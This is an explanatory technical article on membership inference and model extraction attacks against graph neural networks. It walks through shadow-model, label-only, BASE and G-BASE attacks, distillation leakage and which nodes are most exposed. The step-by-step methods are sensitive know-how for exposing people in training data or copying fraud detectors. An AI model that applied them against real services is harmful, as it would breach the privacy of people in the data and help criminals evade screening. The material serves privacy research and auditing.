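# Membership inference and model extraction against graph neural networks, and why federated training does not stop them

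## Graph neural networks, their queries and the two attacks

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of objects and the links between them. Companies use GNNs to recommend products, screen transactions for fraud and predict the properties of molecules. Many of these models answer queries through a service, and the answers can reveal more than the owner intended. In membership inference, an outsider uses the answers to work out whether a particular person, link or whole graph was in the training data. In model extraction, the outsider uses them to train a copy of the model. Researchers first developed both attacks against models that treat every record separately, but a GNN's answer about one object depends on the objects around it. This changes what an attacker needs to know and can learn.

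### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Each node has features, a list of numbers that describe it, and may have a label, the category the model should learn to predict. Cora, a small citation graph used in many experiments on these attacks, is a typical example. In *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, Khosla (2026) describes its 2,708 nodes as research articles, with an edge joining two articles when one cites the other. The features record which of 1,433 words occur in an article's abstract, and the label is one of seven subject categories.

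An ordinary classifier would read one article's word list and guess the subject. A GNN also reads the word lists of the articles nearby. It does so by message passing, the step in which the model updates a node's representation from the representations of its neighbours. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, write the general formula as

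$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \text{UPDATE}\left(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(\ell)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $\ell$ layers, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGGREGATE combines the neighbours' representations into one and must give the same result whatever their order. UPDATE combines that result with the node's own representation. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) described a scheme of this kind and showed that at least eight existing models fit it.

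GNN designs differ mainly in how they aggregate. A graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a weighted sum whose weights depend only on how many neighbours each node has. GraphSAGE commonly averages over a random sample of the neighbours. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

Suppose every node has a single feature, and each layer of message passing replaces a node's value with the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. Node *v* has the value 2 and two neighbours, *a* with 4 and *b* with 6. Node *a* has one other neighbour, *c*, with 12. After one layer, *v* has the value (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4, *a* has (4 + 2 + 12)/3 = 6 and *b* has (6 + 2)/2 = 4. After a second layer, *v* has (4 + 6 + 4)/3, or about 4.67.

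If we delete the edge between *a* and *c* and start again, *v* still holds 4 after one layer, but *a* holds only (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so *v* ends at (4 + 3 + 4)/3, or about 3.67. The features and edges of *v* have not changed, but the value of *c*, two steps away, had been reaching *v* through *a*. In general, the output of an *L*-layer model for a node depends on everything within *L* steps of that node, which is called its *L*-hop neighbourhood. A real GNN also multiplies the values by learned weights and applies a non-linear function at each layer, but the dependence is the same.

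At the last layer, softmax turns the node's representation into a prediction vector, a list of class probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The model therefore tends to assign higher probabilities to the correct labels of nodes it trained on than to those of similar nodes outside the training set, and membership inference uses that difference.

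### Tasks and training settings

GNNs handle three kinds of task, and the task determines what counts as one record. In Khosla's examples, a node-level task predicts the function of one protein in a network of interacting proteins, a link-level task recommends a friendship, and a graph-level task classifies a whole molecule as toxic or not. A graph-level task also needs a readout function, which combines all the node representations into a single vector for the graph. Commercial services already offer several of these tasks. AWS's *Gremlin inference queries in Neptune ML*, part of the manual for Amazon's graph database Neptune, lists node classification, edge classification and link prediction among them.

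Developers also train GNNs in two settings. In the inductive setting, they train on one set of nodes and the edges among them, and leave the test nodes and all their edges out of the graph. In the transductive setting, they train on the whole graph and hide only some of the labels, which the model must predict.

In the inductive setting, a node is a member if it was in the training graph. In the transductive setting, membership depends on the definition, because a node with a hidden label still passes its features to its neighbours during training and so influences the learned weights, even though the loss never uses its label. He, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, call membership inference "trivial" in this setting because a transductive model can only give predictions for nodes that were in its training data. *Graph Transductive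 Defense* (2024) counts a node as a member only if it belongs to the training split, whose labels the model learned from. This definition leaves the attacker something to infer, but it is whether training used the node's label rather than whether the node was in the training data.

Lassila and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Khosla all work in the inductive setting for this reason. Lassila and colleagues add that a transductive model raises few privacy concerns anyway, since it mostly stays with the party that holds the data. Hosted services make this less safe to assume. According to AWS's *Making predictions based on evolving graph data*, Neptune's transductive mode looks up predictions computed at training time. A customer could still offer these lookups to outsiders through an application.

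### What a query contains

GraphStorm's *Real-time Inference on Amazon SageMaker*, the manual page for an open-source library that deploys GNNs, includes a sample query. The query is structured text with three main parts: a list of nodes, each with an identifier, a type and its features; a list of edges, each given by its two end nodes; and a list of targets, the nodes for which the caller wants a prediction. The sample reply gives 14 numbers for one target. The thirteenth, 0.277, is the largest, so the model assigns that node to the thirteenth class. The manual calls these numbers logits, a term for raw scores, but they sum to 1 and so look like an ordinary prediction vector.

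In that design the caller supplies the neighbourhood, while other services store it. AWS's *Amazon Neptune Database now integrates with GraphStorm for scalable graph machine learning* (2025) describes endpoints that fetch the surrounding subgraph from the database on demand and return a prediction in under a second, for uses such as fraud detection. The number of layers in the model determines how many hops the service fetches, according to AWS's *Neptune ML predicates used in Gremlin inference queries*. By default the service samples neighbours at random, so repeating a query can return a slightly different prediction.

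If the service stores the target node's neighbourhood, the attacker gets an answer based on the real edges without knowing any of them, but cannot vary them directly. If the caller supplies the neighbourhood, the attacker must know the edges, guess them or leave them out, but can try several versions. He et al. study the two extremes. Their 0-hop query contains only the target node's features and a loop from the node to itself, so that the input still counts as a graph. Their 2-hop query contains the node and its surroundings out to two steps. Querying a node both ways gives two prediction vectors, and an attacker can use either or both.

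Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks* that a member's neighbourhood as the attacker knows it can differ from the one the model trained on. Even an attacker who knows the graph well may therefore not reproduce the training conditions. Khosla kept a trained model fixed, queried the same Cora nodes with all their edges and with none, and found large differences between the two sets of prediction vectors. This means that what an attacker knows about edges affects how well membership inference works.

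### The two attacks

Both attacks usually assume black-box access, in which the attacker sees only the model's answers. With white-box access, the attacker also sees the model's parameters. Even with black-box access, it matters whether the service returns the whole prediction vector or only the predicted label.

In membership inference, the attacker has a candidate record, such as a node with its features and perhaps some of its edges, and wants to know whether the target model, the deployed model under attack, was trained on it. The attacker often also has similar data and uses it to train a shadow model as a stand-in for the target. Since the attacker knows which records the shadow model was trained on, they can learn how its answers differ between those records (members) and others (non-members). The attacker then queries the target model about the candidate, compares the answer with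 that pattern and guesses whether the candidate is a member.

Olatunji and colleagues give an example of the harm. A researcher trains a GNN on the social connections among patients infected with COVID-19. An attacker who establishes that a certain person was in the training graph learns that this person was infected, even if none of the features relate to disease. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same point about medical studies of rare diseases, where taking part in itself reveals the diagnosis.

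Model extraction needs no candidate record. The attacker has query access and a query budget, the number of queries that money, time or rate limits allow. The attacker submits real or invented nodes or subgraphs, records the answers and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them. The surrogate is a working copy that the attacker can run at will. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a copy of a fraud detector exposes its decision boundaries, which criminals can use to get past the screening. They can test variations of a transaction on the surrogate without the bank seeing the attempts.

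Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for extraction. Some attackers want the model itself, which was expensive to develop. Others want a copy whose parameters they can inspect to prepare further attacks on the original, such as membership inference. Attackers can't count on recovering the exact original parameters from the model's answers alone, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. In many common networks, for example, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number does not change the network's behaviour. In practice, attackers therefore aim for a model that behaves like the original.

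Several organisations can also train one model together through federated learning. Each organisation, called a client, keeps its own data and sends model updates to a server, which combines them into a global model. The finished global model answers queries like any other model, and both attacks need only those answers.

### Measuring success

Membership inference is a yes-or-no test, so researchers measure it with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags as members. Most attacks give each node a score, and the attacker chooses a threshold above which to call a node a member. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect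 attack.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) introduced membership advantage in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. They define it using a game in which a fair coin flip determines whether the attacker receives a record from the training data or one from the general population, and the attacker has to say which. The advantage is twice the probability of a correct answer, minus one. Because the coin is fair, that probability is ½ TPR + ½ (1 − FPR), so the advantage is TPR − FPR.

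Suppose two attacks are each run on the same 100 members and 100 non-members. The broad attack flags 60 members and 40 non-members, while the cautious attack flags 20 members and no non-members. For the last two rows of the table, we assume that neither attack can rank nodes within its flagged group or within its unflagged group.

| Measure | Broad attack | Cautious attack |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 60% | 20% |
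| FPR | 40% | 0% |
| Correct answers out of 200 | 120 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Membership advantage | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 1.5% | about 21% |

Three of the measures are the same for both attacks, but the attacks are very different for the people in the data. When the broad attack labels someone a member, it is right 60% of the time, but only because the example has equal numbers of members and non-members. With 10,000 non-members instead of 100, it would flag 4,000 of them along with its 60 members, so fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would be members. The cautious attack flags 20 people, all of whom were in the training data.

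Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue for these reasons that researchers should report the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%. In their test on an image classifier, a simple attack that labels low-loss records as members recognised non-members well but could not reliably identify members. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. Its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was zero.

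This measure is hard to use on small graphs. If half of Cora's nodes are non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows only one false positive among those 1,354 nodes, so a single node can change the result a lot. Membership advantage is more stable on such graphs, but it doesn't distinguish confident identifications of members from lucky guesses.

Model extraction has two common measures, accuracy and fidelity, and *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses both. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the surrogate classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate and the target model give the same prediction, whether right or wrong. If the target model is right on 80 of 100 test nodes, a surrogate that repeats all 100 answers has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A surrogate that corrects ten of the errors and repeats every other answer scores 90%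 on both. A competitor would prefer to sell the second surrogate, while a fraudster would prefer the first because it reproduces the mistakes the fraudster hopes to exploit.

Fidelity figures can be misleading. Researchers usually compute them on ordinary test data, but the fraudster cares about unusual inputs close to the decision boundary, where two models that mostly agree may well disagree. Fidelity can also be high simply because both models are accurate. If the target model and the surrogate each classify 95% of the test nodes correctly, they must agree on at least 90% of them, even if the surrogate's maker never queried the target model.

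## Inferring whether a node was in the training graph

Suppose a target model gives a node's correct label a probability of 0.9. An attacker can't tell from this alone whether the node was in the training graph, because one model might be that confident only about nodes in its training graph, while another is that confident about almost every node. Attackers usually compare the prediction with those of a shadow model, whose training nodes they know.

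### The shadow-model attack

Researchers devised this attack in 2017, and in 2021 Olatunji and colleagues and He and colleagues adapted it to GNNs. It has five steps:

1. The attacker obtains a graph similar to the one behind the target model, with features, edges and labels. Against a model of citations, this could be a different set of articles from the same field.
2. The attacker splits the nodes into two groups and trains a shadow GNN on one group and the edges within it.
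3. The attacker queries the shadow model about every node in both groups and labels each prediction vector "member" or "non-member", according to the node's group.
4. The attacker trains a second model, the attack classifier, to predict these labels from the prediction vectors.
5. The attacker queries the target model about the candidate node and gives the prediction vector to the attack classifier, which returns a guess.

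Both teams used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that doesn't use a graph, as the attack classifier. Olatunji and colleagues normally gave it the whole prediction vector, while He and colleagues gave it only the two largest probabilities, in order of size. Using only these two discards which classes they belong to, but it lets an attacker train the classifier on a graph with six classes and use it against a model with seventy.

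Olatunji and colleagues first trained the shadow model to reproduce the target model's prediction vectors, which takes one query for every node in the shadow model's training set. When they trained it on the true labels instead, which takes no queries, the attack worked about as well. An attacker can therefore do all the preparation offline and query the target model only once per candidate, so an owner who monitors query volume would see little that is unusual.

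### What the first attacks achieved

Olatunji and colleagues attacked four types of two-layer GNN: GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and SGC (a GCN without the non-linear functions between layers). They used three citation graphs (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed) and two larger graphs, from Flickr and Reddit, and included each node's known neighbourhood in the query. When they added noise to a GCN's prediction vectors, too little to change any predicted label, the attack still had an AUC of 0.81 on Cora, 0.88 on CiteSeer and 0.68 on PubMed. PubMed has only three classes, so its prediction vectors carry less information than those for Cora and CiteSeer. Its nodes also have the fewest features of the three citation graphs, so the model has a smaller first layer and, the team suggests, less capacity to memorise.

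He et al. tested which kind of query reveals the most about membership. They attacked GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN (which sums the neighbours' representations) on Cora, CiteSeer, an extended version of Cora and a social network of LastFM users. Their 0-hop attack, which uses only the node's features, was right 79.1% of the time against GraphSAGE on CiteSeer. It beat the 2-hop attack, even though a 2-hop query contains more information. He et al. attribute this to neighbourhoods that mix members with non-members, because a non-member surrounded by members can get a prediction that looks like a member's, and vice versa. An attack that combined the prediction vectors from both queries did best.

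Olatunji and colleagues concluded that graph structure contributes more to membership leakage in GNNs than overfitting does. Researchers usually attribute membership inference to overfitting, in which a model learns its training data so closely that it does much worse on new data. But when the team deliberately overfitted their models on Flickr, the attack became less successful against every design except GAT. The overfitted models had become very confident about non-members as well as members, so confidence no longer separated the two groups.

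Their own figures suggest a narrower conclusion. The overfitted GCN classified 70% of its training nodes correctly but only 13% of the test nodes. An attacker who knows each node's true label could guess "member" whenever the model gets the label right. This gives a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 13%, so a membership advantage of 0.57. The attack classifier had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.70, or an advantage of about 0.29 if members and non-members were equally common. Overfitting had moved the evidence of membership from the model's confidence to the correctness of its predictions, and the attack classifier never saw whether a prediction was correct.

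### When the service returns only a label

When a service hides its probabilities, an attacker can still check whether its predicted labels are correct. Conti, Picek and colleagues (2022) use this in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks*. They measure how much an attacker can corrupt a node's input before the model stops giving the correct label, expecting the stability of the model's answers to differ between members and non-members.

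The attack classifier receives three groups of inputs. The first is the node's true label, its number of neighbours and whether it has any. The second comes from 0-hop queries in which the attacker overwrites a random share of the node's features with the largest or smallest value that features can take, and records for each share whether the predicted label is still correct. The third comes from queries that include the direct neighbours. The attacker removes the node's edges one at a time while also overwriting features, and records whether the model still classifies the node correctly and what share of its neighbours the model classifies correctly. The other steps follow the ordinary shadow-model attack.

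This attack takes far more queries than reading a prediction vector. For a node with five neighbours, removing the edges one at a time takes six queries, from all five edges to none. If the attacker repeats these queries with five different fractions of the features overwritten, once with the largest value and once with the smallest, one candidate takes 60 queries. The attacker must also know the true labels of the node and its neighbours.

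Conti and colleagues report accuracy, precision and AUC of around 60% for their label-only attack on most of the datasets and GNN designs they tried. He and colleagues report a higher figure, 79.1%, but their experiments differ. When Conti and colleagues ran probability-based attacks under their own conditions, some of their label-only results were as good or better. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes the attack more laborious but does not always make it less accurate. These measures are averages, so they do not show whether the attack identifies any members with near certainty.

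### Comparing a node's loss with other models

All these attacks rely on a classifier to learn what distinguishes members from non-members. Lassila and colleagues instead derived what the attacker should calculate, extending a 2019 result about separate records to graphs.

The attacker starts with a prior probability λ that the node *v* is a member. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds, λ/(1 − λ), by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the target model's parameters θ if *v* was in the training data divided by their probability if it was not. Suppose that training produces each possible set of parameters with a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{total loss}}$, so that parameters which fit the data better are more likely. Adding *v* to the data then multiplies the weight of θ by $e^{-\ell_\theta(v)}$, where $\ell_\theta(v)$ is the target model's loss on *v*. It also reweights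 every other possible model by the same rule, so the likelihood ratio is the target model's factor divided by the average factor over the models that training could have produced.

Because the loss is a negative logarithm, $e^{-\ell_\theta(v)}$ is just the probability given to the correct label. Writing it as $p_\theta(v)$, and its average over the other models as $\bar{p}(v)$, we get

$$\frac{P(\text{member})}{P(\text{non-member})} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \times \frac{p_\theta(v)}{\bar{p}(v)}$$

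The attacker cannot list every model that training could have produced, so they estimate the average from a handful of shadow models. Lassila and colleagues call this attack BASE. They train the shadow models in pairs and split the nodes evenly between the two models in each pair, so every node is in the training data of exactly half the models. An offline version uses only the shadow models trained without the candidate node.

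Suppose an attacker has eight shadow models and considers two nodes, A and B, with even prior odds (λ = ½). The odds then convert to a probability, used as the score, of $p_\theta / (p_\theta + \bar{p})$.

| | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the target model | 0.105 | 0.051 |
| Probability of the correct label under the target model | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Loss under each of the four shadow models trained with the node | 0.223 | 0.030 |
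| Loss under each of the four shadow models trained without it | 1.204 | 0.186 |
| Average probability of the correct label over all eight | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ratio of target to average | 1.64 | 1.06 |
| Score | 0.62 | 0.51 |

On Cora, with eight shadow models, a threshold of about 0.60 kept the FPR of BASE at 1%. The attacker therefore calls A a member and does not flag B. A is hard to classify for models that did not train on it, so the target model's confidence on A suggests membership. Most models classify B confidently whether or not they trained on it. An attack that used only the target model's loss would rank B above A, because B has the lower loss.

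The formula also limits which nodes this attack can expose. The target model's probability cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed $1/(1 + \bar{p})$. With a threshold of 0.60, BASE can never flag a node to which the shadow models give an average probability above about 0.66. This puts at risk the people whose records are unusual enough that other models misclassify them.

The score is not a well-calibrated probability of membership. In the experiments on Cora, raising the threshold from about 0.60 to 0.69 cut the FPR from 1% to 0.1% and the TPR from 15.7% to 3.8%. If members and non-members are equally common, about nine in ten nodes scoring between those thresholds were members, whereas a well-calibrated score would imply six or seven in ten. Actual training does not produce models with the probabilities the derivation assumes, and eight shadow models give only a rough average.

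An attacker must therefore choose the threshold by trial, without knowing which nodes are members. Lassila and colleagues suggest using some shadow models as practice targets, because the attacker knows their members and can find the threshold that gives the desired FPR. Thresholds varied little between targets (a standard deviation of about 0.01 on Cora at an FPR of 1%), and those chosen this way gave an FPR close to the intended 1% on the real target models.

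### Adding the neighbourhood

In a graph, the target model's loss on *v* depends on the edges in the query, and the presence of *v* also changes the answers for its neighbours. The rule for graphs takes account of both. It has the same form as before, but replaces the loss of *v* with

$$S_\theta(v) = \ell_\theta(v) + \sum_{u \in N_L(v)} m_u \left[\ell_\theta(u \text{ with } v) - \ell_\theta(u \text{ without } v)\right]$$

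The sum runs over the nodes *u* in the *L*-hop neighbourhood of *v*, and $m_u$ is 1 if *u* is a member and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is the change in the loss on *u* when the attacker adds *v* to the graph. If the target model trained on both nodes, it learned to classify *u* with messages from *v* included, so it may do worse on *u* when *v* is missing. If it does, the bracketed term is negative, which lowers $S_\theta(v)$ and raises the odds that *v* is a member.

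Suppose node A in the table has one neighbour *u*, which is a member, and A's own losses are unchanged. The target model's loss on *u* is 0.20 with A in the graph and 0.35 without it, so $S_\theta$ is 0.105 − 0.15 = −0.045. Suppose also that the bracketed term is −0.10 for the shadow models trained with A and zero for those trained without it. With these values, the score of A rises only from 0.62 to 0.64, but a node may have dozens of neighbours.

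This rule also explains why neither query that He and colleagues compared is ideal. The best query contains *v*, the neighbours that were members and the edges among them, because the model trained on that graph. A 0-hop query leaves those neighbours out, and a full 2-hop query adds others that were not in the training graph. The attacker doesn't know which neighbours are members, so the optimal rule averages the score over every possible assignment of membership to the other nodes, weighting each assignment by its probability given the target model.

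There are too many assignments to go through, so the practical version, G-BASE, draws a small sample of them. The simplest method makes each node a member independently with probability λ. A better-informed method first runs BASE on every node, using features alone, then draws each node's membership with the probability that BASE gives it. Lassila and colleagues also tried a Markov chain method, which starts from a random assignment, repeatedly flips the membership of a few nodes, and tends to keep changes that fit the target model better.

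Even with sampling, following the rule strictly would mean training new shadow models for every candidate and every assignment. For 1,000 candidates, eight assignments and eight shadow models each, that is 64,000 models. G-BASE reuses the same eight throughout. BASE uses fewer queries than G-BASE, with one query of the target model per candidate. G-BASE compares the graph with and without the candidate under each assignment, so eight assignments can take 16 queries. It also works only if the service lets the caller supply the neighbourhood. RMIA, a rival attack, ranks nodes in the same order as BASE at one of its settings, but it also requires the models' outputs on a large sample of other records.

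### Results at low false positive rates

Lassila and colleagues compared their attacks with LiRA, an attack by Carlini and colleagues, and with the attack classifiers from the earlier papers, which they strengthened by using several shadow models. LiRA fits one bell curve to the candidate's confidence scores under shadow models trained with it and another to its scores under models trained without it, and checks which curve better fits the target model's output. Each cell of the table gives the AUC with eight shadow models, followed by the TPR at an FPR of 1%. A random guess would score 0.50 and 1%. The G-BASE column uses BASE to draw the assignments.

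| Graph (target model) | Earlier classifier, 0-hop | LiRA | BASE | G-BASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (GCN) | 0.69; 3.1% | 0.82; 8.2% | 0.81; 15.7% | 0.77; 15.6% |
| CiteSeer (GAT) | 0.73; 5.2% | 0.85; 15.7% | 0.84; 20.0% | 0.82; 20.3% |
| PubMed (GraphSAGE) | 0.50; 1.0% | 0.53; 1.2% | 0.57; 2.9% | 0.63; 5.2% |
| Flickr (GCN) | 0.50; 1.0% | 0.51; 1.1% | 0.56; 2.0% | 0.58; 2.5% |
| Amazon Photo (GAT) | 0.52; 1.4% | 0.55; 2.3% | 0.57; 2.4% | 0.57; 3.9% |
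| GitHub (GraphSAGE) | 0.50; 1.0% | 0.51; 1.0% | 0.55; 2.1% | 0.58; 3.0% |

On the four larger graphs, the earlier classifier was little or no better than guessing. G-BASE improved on BASE on these graphs by using the neighbourhood, and on Flickr it did even better with simple coin tosses (an AUC of 0.60 and a TPR of 3.0%). Even these low rates expose some members. If half of PubMed's 19,717 nodes are members, G-BASE correctly flags about 520 of them while wrongly flagging about 100 non-members. The earlier classifier correctly flags fewer than 100 members for the same number of wrongly flagged non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, G-BASE has a TPR of 1.2% on PubMed, compared with 0.1% for the earlier classifier.

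LiRA gains much more than BASE from extra shadow models. With 128 of them, its TPR at an FPR of 1% rises to 35.5% on Cora and 47.5% on CiteSeer, while BASE reaches only 19.8% and 24.0%. BASE loses despite being derived from an optimal rule because it only approximates that rule. The approximation probably hurts because BASE pools all the shadow models into one average and so ignores which of them trained on the candidate, whereas LiRA compares those that did with those that didn't. Lassila and colleagues regard attacks with so many shadow models as proofs of concept, since an attacker often lacks the compute to train that many on a large graph. That is less reassuring for a graph the size of Cora, where training a GNN takes little compute. On PubMed, where training takes more, LiRA with 128 shadow models still did worse than G-BASE with eight.

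Some of these results conflict with the earlier papers. He et al. found that combining 0-hop and 2-hop answers gave the strongest attack, but when Lassila et al. gave both to the classifier, its AUC on Cora fell from 0.69 to 0.64. They had removed half the edges from the 2-hop queries, which may account for part of the difference. The classifier's AUC of 0.50 on PubMed is also far below the 0.68 that Olatunji et al. reported. The target models differed, and Olatunji et al. used smaller training sets, with 4,500 nodes from PubMed rather than about half the graph. Success rates depend on how the owner trained the model as well as on the attack.

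Lassila and colleagues used only target models whose accuracy was at least eight percentage points higher on the training nodes than on the test nodes, because models with a very small gap are often hard to attack. On Cora the gap was about 15 points. They consider gaps of this size realistic, but an owner whose model generalises better should expect a lower risk than the table shows. Their choice also shows that overfitting still matters for GNNs, even if graph structure adds to the leak.

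### How much the attacker needs to know

The shadow-model attack assumes that the attacker has data like the owner's. To test this assumption, Olatunji and colleagues attacked models trained on Cora with shadow models trained on CiteSeer. They sorted the largest probabilities in each vector so that the different class counts did not matter. Precision did not fall, and for GAT it rose by 8%, to 0.72. Recall fell by 13% for GCN and by 16% for GAT and SGC, so the attack found fewer members.

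The attacker does not need to know the target model's design either. Olatunji and colleagues found that a GCN generally served well as the shadow model whatever the target was, although the attack weakened noticeably against GraphSAGE on Cora and CiteSeer. The attack by He and colleagues reportedly remained effective when the shadow model's design or data differed from the target's. Conti and colleagues got better results in most cases after relaxing the assumption that these match, which suggests that their original shadow models did not match the target especially well.

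Attacks that compare losses are less reliable than attack classifiers when the shadow models differ from the target. Lassila and colleagues trained a GCN on 35% of Cora and attacked it with GAT shadow models trained on 50% of the nodes with a different optimiser. Every attack lost at least ten percentage points of AUC. LiRA lost 20, and at low FPRs it did worse than the classifiers it had beaten easily when the shadow models matched the target. The offline version of BASE had the highest TPR at low FPRs. An attack classifier learns a general pattern, such as higher confidence for members, which can carry over from one model to another. LiRA and BASE depend on what the shadow models predict for one particular node, so the resemblance between these models and the target matters more.

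They also need more data about the candidate. Lassila and colleagues give the attacker the entire graph from which the owner drew the training nodes, including all features and labels, so the shadow models can train on the candidate itself. By contrast, He and colleagues assume a shadow graph that shares no nodes or edges with the owner's. Lassila and colleagues argue that their assumption suits auditing, where an owner wants to know the worst case. An outsider would have this much data only if most of the graph were public, which is true of citation graphs but not of patient graphs.

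Knowing the edges is less important. BASE and the 0-hop attack of He and colleagues work without any, and G-BASE, which uses them, did no better than BASE on Cora and CiteSeer at an FPR of 1%. Edges helped on the larger graphs, and on PubMed they raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.63. Knowing the edges more accurately doesn't guarantee a better attack, though. In one setting, Olatunji and colleagues cut all links between members and non-members, so the attacker knew each member's exact training neighbourhood. The attack was about as successful as before on Cora and CiteSeer and less successful on Flickr, although they had expected it to become easier.

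### Attacks through a distilled student

An owner can also avoid exposing the GNN by deploying a student, a smaller, faster model trained to reproduce the prediction vectors of the GNN, its teacher. Companies often use this technique, called knowledge distillation. The student can be an MLP that reads only a node's features, so it needs no graph once deployed. Some developers also expect distillation to protect the teacher's training data. Agbaje, Anjum and colleagues, in *Unveiling Graph Copycats* (2026), tested whether an attacker who can query only the student can identify the nodes the teacher trained on.

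In the easier of their two scenarios, the teacher and the student train on the same private graph. The attacker trains another MLP on similar data without a teacher, queries both MLPs about each node and divides one prediction vector by the other, class by class. The attacker passes the result through an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore its input, and flags the nodes whose results are restored least accurately. With a GCN as the teacher, this attack had an AUC of 0.96 on Cora and 0.97 on both CiteSeer and PubMed. It was weaker elsewhere, with an AUC of 0.67 for a GraphSAGE teacher on a graph of computer science co-authors.

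Those scores are weak evidence that the leak comes from the teacher. The student trained on the same nodes and their labels, so it could have memorised them without the teacher. Agbaje and colleagues also stress that the attacker's own MLP is important, because the AUC on Cora fell from 0.96 to 0.13 without it. But an AUC of 0.13 means that the attack ranked most members below most non-members, so reversing every guess would give an AUC of 0.87. Most of the signal was already in the student's answers, and the MLP mainly changed its direction.

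The harder scenario is a better test of distillation because the student trains on a separate graph, so any trace of the teacher's nodes must have come through the teacher. The attacker measures how much more strongly the student favours a node's correct label than the attacker's own MLP does. A regression model fitted to non-members estimates how large this difference could be for a node the teacher never saw, and the attacker flags nodes whose difference exceeds the estimate. The AUC was between 0.59 and 0.80 on Cora and CiteSeer, depending on the teacher and the version of the attack, and between 0.51 and 0.65 on six other graphs.

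Agbaje and colleagues put more weight on precision, which reached 90% at an FPR of 1%, and conclude that the attack identifies some members with high confidence. Yet precision was close to 88.9% on almost every graph, including those where the AUC was barely above 0.5. Random guessing would give this precision if eight-ninths of the test nodes were members, and in that case a precision of 90% at an FPR of 1% corresponds to a TPR of only about 1.1%. The AUCs, which are better evidence, show that some information about the teacher's training nodes can pass through distillation to a student that never saw them, but not that an attacker could use it to identify individual members reliably.

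## How graph structure changes membership risk

The first studies of GNNs disagreed about how far overfitting explains membership leakage. Olatunji and colleagues concluded that graph structure matters more than overfitting, but He and colleagues found that attacks worked better against models that overfitted more. Their GraphSAGE model for LastFM was 16.4 percentage points more accurate on training nodes than on test nodes, and the 2-hop attack was right 63.7% of the time. On CiteSeer, the gap was 26.1 points and the attack was right 70.0% of the time. Later work found that the risk depends on where a node sits in the graph, how the owner chose the training nodes and which edges the query includes.

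### Which nodes are most at risk

He and colleagues sorted nodes by three properties and measured the attack's AUC separately for each group. These are their examples for GraphSAGE:

| Property of the node | Graph and attack | AUC, low group | AUC, high group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree (number of edges) | Cora, 0-hop | 0.849 (lowest quarter) | 0.775 (highest quarter) |
| Density of its 2-hop neighbourhood | Extended Cora, 0-hop | 0.799 (below 0.25) | 0.867 (above 0.75) |
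| Similarity of its features to those of its 2-hop neighbourhood | CiteSeer, 2-hop | 0.657 (below 0.25) | 0.829 (above 0.75) |

He and colleagues suggest that a high degree protects a node because its neighbours' features obscure its own, and that a dense neighbourhood exposes it because the node takes part in more aggregation steps during training. These may not be separate effects. Density is the number of edges as a share of all possible pairs, so a node whose only neighbour has no other links has a density of 1, while the neighbourhood of a high-degree node is usually sparse. The dense group may therefore consist largely of low-degree nodes, and they did not vary one property while holding the other fixed.

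Message passing also makes neighbours' prediction vectors similar. On Flickr, Olatunji and colleagues found that the attack classifier tended to make the same guess about a node and its neighbours, even though it never saw the edges. Against GraphSAGE, it often flagged a member correctly but wrongly flagged the member's neighbours too. A person who was never in the data can therefore be mistaken for a member because their friends are members.

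The labels of a node's neighbours also matter. In *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks*, Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure how far a model has memorised a node's label. They take the average probability of the correct label under models trained with the node and subtract the average under models trained without it. They count the node as memorised if the difference exceeds 0.5. In the earlier BASE attack example, node A would score 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, right at the threshold, and node B would score 0.97 − 0.83 = 0.14.

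One study trained GCNs on five synthetic versions of Cora that differed in homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. The share of memorised nodes fell as homophily rose, and reached zero when every edge joined nodes with the same label. In such a graph, a node's neighbours indicate its label, so the model can learn a general rule. In a heterophilic graph, where linked nodes mostly have different labels, training still pushed the model to treat linked nodes alike. This did not help the model fit the labels, so it could reduce the training loss only by memorising them. The most memorised nodes had labels that differed from those of nodes with similar features.

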